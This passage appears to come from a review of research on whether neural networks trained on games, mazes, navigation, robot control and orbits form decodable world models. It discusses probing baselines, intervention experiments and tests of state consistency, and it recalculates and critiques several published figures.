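Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 texts, each containing five pairs of grids from before and after a program runs, followed by the program. The texts leave out the grids in between. At the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

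While the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard ran the commands written so far and recorded the robot's state. Probes then predicted three parts of this state from the model's activations, averaged over the layers: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

For the control, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations but changed what the commands mean. They ran the programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting states.

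| Command | Original meaning | "Flip" | "Adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move forward |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move forward | move forward | turn left |
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turnRight, move". Under the original meanings, it ends up one square to the east, facing east. Under the flipped meanings, it ends up one square to the west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings, it moves one square north and then turns to face west. If the activations contain only a list of commands, a probe should learn any of these meanings about equally well. If they contain the robot's real state, the original meanings should be easier to learn.

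| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Smaller MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scores higher on the original meanings than on the invented ones, and Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the activations record only the text. The raw scores mean little on their own, because the larger MLP gets 76.1 for a language the model never encountered. Only about six points of its 82.3 distinguish the real meanings from invented ones.

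Both alternatives are flawed controls, and their flaws have opposite effects. As Jin and Rinard point out, the flipped path mirrors the real one unless an obstacle gets in the way. A probe can therefore derive much of the flipped state from the real state, which makes the gap too small. Under the adversarial meanings, four of the five commands turn the robot, up from two under the original meanings. This makes the robot's direction harder for any probe to track, which probably makes the gap too large.

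The control was most useful early in training. About a fifth of the way through, the model wrote the same program of nine pickMarker commands regardless of the grids. Probes scored well then because they had only one trivial program to learn, and they scored just as well on the flipped meanings. They did better on the original meanings only later, as the model learned to write correct programs.

Jin and Rinard also claim that the model encodes what it is going to write, but the evidence for this is weaker and depends on a lead of 1.7 points. For the state two commands ahead, the larger MLP scored 77.3, while a baseline that takes the exact current state and assumes no change would score 75.6. For one command ahead, the probe scored 79.2, below the baseline's 83.9. The baseline does have an unfair advantage, because it is given the exact current state.

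The method is called "semantic probing interventions", but it changes the labels and leaves the activations unchanged. It therefore tests what the probe contributes, not whether the model uses the robot's state to generate the next command.

### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that learned from rewards instead of predicting the next item in a sequence. The agent cannot see, and it moves through virtual copies of real houses towards a point such as "5 metres north, 2 metres west". At each step it receives the goal and its position and heading relative to the start, and an LSTM carries its memory from step to step. It reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses it had never visited.

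To measure how direct its routes were, they used success weighted by path length (SPL). If $S_i$ is 1 for a successful trip and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $p_i$ the length of the agent's route, then

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\, \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}.$$

The blind agent scored 62.9%. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall in its way scored 46.0%, even with an oracle telling it which way to turn at each wall.

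The agent has no collision sensor, but a linear probe on its memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 entries reached 96%. An agent that tries to move and finds its position unchanged has hit something, so the network needed to compare only two consecutive position readings.

Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoding network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of a trip, limited to places within 2.5 metres of its route. They scored each plan by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The average was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network led along the same routes. The decoder also learned how houses usually look, so when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew another parallel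 to it, as in a corridor. The plans therefore partly reflect what the decoder learned about houses, but the 20-point difference must come from the memories.

Wijmans and colleagues then gave the original agent's final memory to a follow-up agent of the same design, which learned to use it on the same trip. The follow-up agent's SPL was 85.0%, and it cut out detours that the original agent had made. They compare this figure with the original agent's 62.9%, but a follow-up agent that started with an empty memory reached about 72%, so the memory itself accounts for only about 13 points of the improvement. A memory from an untrained network was no better than an empty one. The original agent's memory helped just as much when the follow-up agent travelled from the goal back to the start.

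This transplant is more like a probe than an intervention. The follow-up agent is a new network that learned to read the memory, so its success shows what the memory contains but not how the original agent used it. Wijmans and colleagues also limited the agent's memory to its most recent observations, and found that performance improved as they raised the limit, up to about a thousand steps. The agent therefore uses information from many steps earlier, though not necessarily in the form of a map.

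The agent's memory was selective, since probes for its past positions did worse on detours than on the rest of the route. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, and suspect that sight let these agents solve the task by simpler means. The BabyAI model that received every layout also represented less of the whole grid than the blindfolded one. Both results would make sense if networks mainly store information they cannot get again from their inputs.

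### Changing the connections of a maze

Mazes are the only setting of this kind where researchers first probed a model's representation of its surroundings and later edited it. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each text lists the pairs of neighbouring squares connected by an open passage, in random order, then the start and the goal, and finally the squares along the shortest path.

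They trained one linear probe for each side of each square, using only the activation at the marker that opens the path. A probe predicted a wall if its score exceeded 0.5. In the best model, the probes were most accurate at the second layer, at over 90%. But many sides can be guessed without the activation. A 6 × 6 maze has 144 sides to label. The 24 on the outer boundary are always walls, and if the maze connects every square without loops, 70 of the other 120 are open. Guessing "wall" on the boundary and "open" everywhere else is then right for 94 sides, or 65%.

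The list of passages is also part of the input, so the network did not have to infer anything about the maze. The probes show that it gathered the scattered list into one vector, which is useful for planning a route. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that linear probes could read the maze from the very best models, but not from some others that also solved mazes well.

Attempts to edit the transformer's representation of the maze along the probes' directions had little success. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a large set. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so the researcher doesn't have to guess beforehand how the transformer divides up the maze.

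Spies and colleagues studied two models, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, attention modules in the first layer copied the two squares of each passage to the semicolon that follows it in the text. The 94.3% model, which represents word order inside its attention modules, encoded each passage with one feature. The 96.6% model, which adds a learned vector for each position in the text, used two features together, one for the particular passage and one that appeared at semicolons in general. They suggest that the earlier edits failed because a probe's direction would mix these two features, so moving along it would also disturb the general one.

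To add a passage, the researchers switched on its feature at every semicolon and checked whether the model's path took the new opening into account. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. Adding passages worked better than removing them. In the 96.6% model, 35% of additions succeeded and no removals did. The removals failed because the test mazes had one more passage than the training mazes, and this model could not solve mazes with longer descriptions. It could sometimes handle an extra passage when it was added through a feature instead of the text.

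These edits are better evidence that a model uses the information it encodes than anything in the BabyAI study, because they changed the route predictably. Their 35% success rate is still far below what the Othello interventions achieved.

### Robots and video models

Vision-language-action models take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) examined one such model, OpenVLA, which is built on the language model Llama 2 7B. At each of 33 layers, one probe predicted whether each of 224 statements about objects was true, such as that one object is on, inside or to the left of another, or that a drawer is open. A second probe did the same for 12 statements about the action, such as that the robot has grasped an object or should move towards a particular one.

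An object is on or inside very few others at any moment, so most of the 224 statements are false and the majority-class score is high. The camera also shows most of the relations directly, so OpenVLA is like the BabyAI model that receives every layout. A successful probe on object relations would therefore show that the network retains information from its camera images, but not that it can track changes out of view.

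*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines the difference between what such policies encode and what governs their movements. It averages the hidden states of the instruction's words at each layer, rescales every entry and trains linear probes on the result. Because the instruction names the target object, a probe could identify the target from the words alone. Even a perfect score would not show that the policy connects the word with the right object on the table, so the score has to be compared with where the robot reaches.

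*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) fits linear probes to the activations of another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, as a lightweight way to monitor it while it runs. As with the detectors for language models, whether the model uses the information a probe finds matters less when the aim is to monitor a robot.

The evidence on video models is weaker. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) studied V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the activations for hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. Liu kept the network frozen and, without using labels, assigned each of its vectors to the nearest of eight learned reference vectors. Liu then compared how often each reference vector was assigned in videos of different actions, using pairs of actions chosen to contrast in grasp angle, object shape or timing.

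The frequencies differed significantly in all three comparisons, but the symbols carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the action. Liu reports this as 1.2% to 3.9% of the three bits that eight symbols can hold. Telling two actions apart takes at most one bit, so 4% to 12% is a fairer figure, though still small.

The method does not decode the state of any object. Videos of two different actions can also differ in their settings, people and camera angles, any of which could change the symbols. Even an untrained, frozen network would pass on these visual differences. Freezing V-JEPA 2 and learning the symbols without labels therefore does not establish Liu's claim that the structure must come from what V-JEPA 2 learned. His comparison with random noise does not address this problem.

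## Does a decodable state show that a model has a world model?

Researchers can read the Othello board from Othello-GPT's activations and change its moves by editing those activations. Some take this as proof that the network has a world model. Others reserve the term for a network that can do much more, so people who accept the same results can still disagree about whether Othello-GPT has one.

### Four claims under one name

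Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, based their definition on probing. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the input that the network receives, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns this input into activations. The network contains a world model if a simple function $g$ can recover a simplified description $\varphi(w)$ of the world from those activations:

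$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w).$$

For Othello, $\alpha(w)$ is the list of moves, $\varphi(w)$ is the board, and $g$ is a linear probe. The researcher has to decide in advance which functions count as simple, because otherwise any output of a complicated $g$ could pass for a description of the world.

They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover $\varphi(w)$ directly from the input. This condition excludes the Othello result for occupied squares, because a weighted sum over the moves can recover them. Finding each disc's owner takes more than a weighted sum, since ownership depends on combinations of moves.

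This definition does not require the network to predict the effects of actions, and accurate predictions alone do not satisfy it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board by looking up the moves in a table. They think it is unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

Researchers who build agents usually expect more of a world model than a decodable state. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) describes a world model as a learned approximation of an environment's dynamics. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) also includes the range of tasks and their rewards, and its preferred test of a world model is how well an agent trained in it performs in the real world.

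The term can therefore cover at least four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Probe alone | Probe with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The current state is decodable | can support it, given good baselines | can support it |
| The state drives the model's predictions | cannot | can, if the output changes as the new state requires |
| General rules update the state | only indirectly, by showing what each layer has computed | partly, if editing an intermediate step changes the result |
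| The state helps with new tasks | cannot | cannot, without testing those tasks |

### Same state, same continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests that use only a model's outputs and apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two histories lead to the same state, the same continuations must be legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after only one of them. The difference may take many moves to appear, so checking only the next move can miss it.

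A small version of the paper's Connect-4 example shows how the tests work. Players drop discs into two columns, A and B, each with room for two discs. Whether the history is "A" or "B", the next disc can go in either column, even though the boards are different.

| Continuation | Legal after history "A" | Legal after history "B" |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | yes | yes |
| AB or BA | yes | yes |
| AA, AAB or ABA | no | yes |
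| BB, ABB or BAB | yes | no |

The compression test compares two histories that lead to the same state. The histories "AB" and "BA" both leave one disc in each column, so a model should accept the same continuations after both. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. If it accepts the continuation "BA" after only one of the two histories, it fails for that pair.

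The distinction test compares histories that lead to different states. The continuations BB, ABB and BAB are legal after "A", but after "B" their last move is illegal. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after "A" and rejects after "B", so a model that does this only for BB has a recall of 1/3. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct. If the model also accepts AA after "A" and rejects it after "B", which is the wrong way round, its precision is 1/2.

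A model that always gives each of two columns a probability of 50% has a recall of 0, even though both moves are legal after either history. Vafa, Chen and colleagues calculate that with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a model that gives every column the same probability would predict a legal next move in over 99% of states without using any information about the board.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

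"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" applies its tests to transformers trained on directions between the start and end points of New York taxi rides. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

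The table compares the new tests with a linear probe for the current intersection and with the share of predicted next turns that were legal. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
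| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

For the random-walk model, the probe finds the intersection 99% of the time, yet the model passes the compression test only half the time. The compression test is much stricter. It samples 30 continuations after one history, and the model fails if any of them contains a turn that is unacceptable after the other history. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, the model would pass half the time. When Vafa, Chen and colleagues checked only one turn ahead, the model scored 100%. A correct map would score 100% on the full test, but a score of 50% does not mean that the model confuses half of Manhattan.

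The shortest-route models were at a further disadvantage because the test histories were random walks, which look nothing like the models' training data. A model trained on efficient routes should also assign a low probability to legal but wasteful turns, which can lower its recall.

The researchers then forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-route model produced a valid route 69% of the time. With 10% replaced, this fell to 8%, while the random-walk model remained at 100%. Probe accuracy also ranks these two models correctly, but the 8-point gap in probe accuracy does little to predict the 92-point gap in valid routes.

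They also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025) describes invented roads and jumps across Central Park in the reconstructed map. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The model's mistakes are therefore not just occasional random errors in following a correct map.

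### The same tests on Othello and chess

The two versions of Othello-GPT gave opposite results:

| Training games | Compression (%) | Distinction, precision (%) | Distinction, recall (%) | Legal games with 10% random detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0 | 65 | 27 | 5 |
| Synthetic | 98 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

Researchers used the synthetic version for most of the probing and editing experiments, and it passes nearly every time. Vafa, Chen and colleagues say the two versions performed similarly on earlier tests, but the championship version already made illegal moves far more often (5.17% against 0.01%). If errors were independent, about 4% of 60-move games would be entirely legal at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. The detour results are close to these figures, so the championship version's collapse may partly reflect its ordinary errors adding up over a game.

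Average scores can also hide rare failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* searched for adversarial sequences, legal chess games chosen to lead a model into an illegal move. It concluded that its models' implicit world models were not sound, and warned that probes might wrongly suggest they were. Soundness is a demanding standard, since a single illegal move disproves it.

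### Learning new tasks from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether what a model has learned helps it with new tasks. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a trained model on 100 labelled game histories, and recorded its predictions for other histories. They repeated this 100 times with new labels.

A model that generalises according to the board should make the same prediction for any two histories that lead to the same board. R-IB measures how consistently it does so. When the boards differ, the predictions should agree no more often than chance, and D-IB measures this. Both measures run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

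Training a transformer to predict Othello moves barely changed its R-IB score (0.703, compared with 0.708 for the same architecture without that training) and worsened its D-IB score (0.624, compared with 0.843). The trained model was especially likely to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues concluded that such models generalise according to the legal moves instead of the full board.

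When they fine-tuned models to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but still gave the right set of legal moves. This need not contradict the high probe scores, which measure accuracy per square. If a probe is right about 99.6% of squares and its errors are independent, it would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time.

Their other results make it hard to conclude that Othello training left nothing useful for new tasks. They tested three tasks whose answers depend on the board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges. The table gives the transformer's accuracy in per cent.

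| Task | Without Othello training | With Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| More discs overall | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Top or bottom half | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Edges | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Vafa, Chang and colleagues report that models with better R-IB and D-IB scores also do better on these tasks. They combine the two scores into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which should be higher for a model that generalises by board. They give its correlations with accuracy on the three tasks as 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960, but without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published tables, with all ten trained and untrained models, gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Higher ratios went with lower accuracy, partly because of one outlier, an untrained recurrent network. The ratio therefore does not predict which models will transfer well on these tasks.

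### Orbits without Newton's law

The same paper tested a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planets. The model learned to predict the planets' positions from 10 million sequences, and its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in new sequences. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

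A larger experiment used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data, on the model's force predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and none was Newton's law. When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search returned Newton's law every time.

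Vafa, Chang and colleagues say that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But each sample was a random set of 1,000 points from the same test set, so the change in formulas between samples is better evidence that no simple law fits the predictions than that the model switches between laws.

One could object that a small planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the model could not have learned that mass from the positions. The researchers partly addressed this by including two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the results were still poor.

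*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the experiment represented space and time. The original setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting vector, so the starting vectors contained no information about which bins were close together. A linear probe on the trained vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This leaves considerable error in calculating the distance to the sun, on which the force depends.

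Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which made long predictions more stable. With a long history of positions, the transformers fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. With only the most recent positions, they developed representations of Newtonian forces. Newton's law can predict the next position from the last two if the time step is small, while fitting an ellipse requires more of the path.

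This shows that transformers can learn a force-based model when the setup favours it, but not that the original transformer had learned one. It also shows that a model can represent an orbit in another useful way, without Newton's variables. Vafa, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a world model the researcher specifies.

Opinions differ on how far the result extends. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says there is "a long way to go" even for basic mechanics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit transformer a foundation model, a term for large models trained on huge datasets and used for many purposes. The objection is reasonable, since training a network only on orbits does little to encourage representations that help with other tasks.

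### Othello-GPT as a collection of local rules

A network may represent the right board without having computed it using anything like the rules of Othello. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence that the network combines many rules that each cover a small part of the board. Roughly, one rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule wrongly applies when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the result.

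The report found something similar in how the network chooses legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line that make a move legal. The report looked at neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each responded to arrangements for a single move. For 75.2% of the arrangements, at least one of these neurons identified the arrangement with an F1 above 0.99. But switching off such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so either each neuron contributes little by itself or others make up for its loss. Some other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

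The report's evidence does not rule out that the network also contains one short, general algorithm, but a comment on the report explains why such an algorithm would be difficult for a transformer. To work out which discs are flipped on move 30, the network needs the board after move 29. But it completes the boards for moves 29 and 30 at about the same layer, so the first is not ready in time to compute the second. The network has to combine partial information about many moves at once, and approximate local rules are one way to do that.

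### Two procedures for tracking a shuffle

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies a simpler problem with several known solutions. The models read up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects after each shuffle. Most experiments used a language model with 160 million parameters.

Some models learned an *associative* procedure. They combined neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combined the results, and so on:

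$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3).$$

After $\ell$ such steps, an activation can hold the combined effect of up to $2^\ell$ shuffles, so seven steps are enough for 100. Until then, an activation late in the sequence holds only the effect of the recent shuffles, not the current order of the objects.

Other models first computed the *parity* of the current order, which is whether reaching it takes an odd or even number of swaps. With three objects, ABC, BCA and CAB are even, while BAC, ACB and CBA are odd. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, and these models then used an associative procedure to find the right one among the rest.

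Linear probes could read the final order from both kinds of model, and their accuracy rose similarly across the layers. Their success at the last layer is unsurprising, because the researchers had trained the models to output the order. A probe for parity, however, succeeded at an early layer in the models that used parity, while in the others it either failed at every layer or succeeded only at the last.

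To check which activations mattered, Li, Guo and Andreas copied activations from one shuffle sequence into another and observed how the answer changed. They found that this test and the probes always indicated the same procedure for a given model. They caution, however, that these patterns of results are necessary for each procedure but don't prove that a model follows it exactly.

Models that used the purely associative procedure generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others did. The others often still got the parity right at lengths where they could no longer give the correct order. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which procedure a model learned.

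Success at tracking one kind of state may also be weak evidence of success at tracking another. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) classifies tasks by how their updates combine. In the easiest class, nothing can overwrite an earlier update, as when tracking which squares are occupied in Othello. In the hardest, updates can combine without restriction, as when shuffling five objects. A network could track states in the easiest class perfectly and still be unable to track those in the hardest.

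### Does a patchwork count as a world model?

A network that computes the right board with a collection of local rules still represents the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model does not restrict how the network computes its activations, so the bag-of-heuristics account does not count against a world model in their sense. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that Othello-GPT learns an internal model of the board and the rules. It treats the pathways through which the activations affect the predicted moves as part of this model.

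The reply's claim about the board is convincing. When researchers edited the activations to describe boards that no legal game could produce, the network still predicted the right moves, so its local rules work far beyond the positions it was trained on. Its claim about the game's rules is weaker, because correct results on an 8 × 8 board do not show that the network applies one flipping rule everywhere.

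Some critics question whether the dispute matters. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) uses cases from philosophy to argue that having a world model is not enough for human-like understanding. But whether a network uses general rules also matters in practice. A program with the general flipping rule could play on a 10 × 10 board once someone changed the board size. A network whose rules apply only to particular squares, such as A4 and B4, would have to learn new rules for the added squares.
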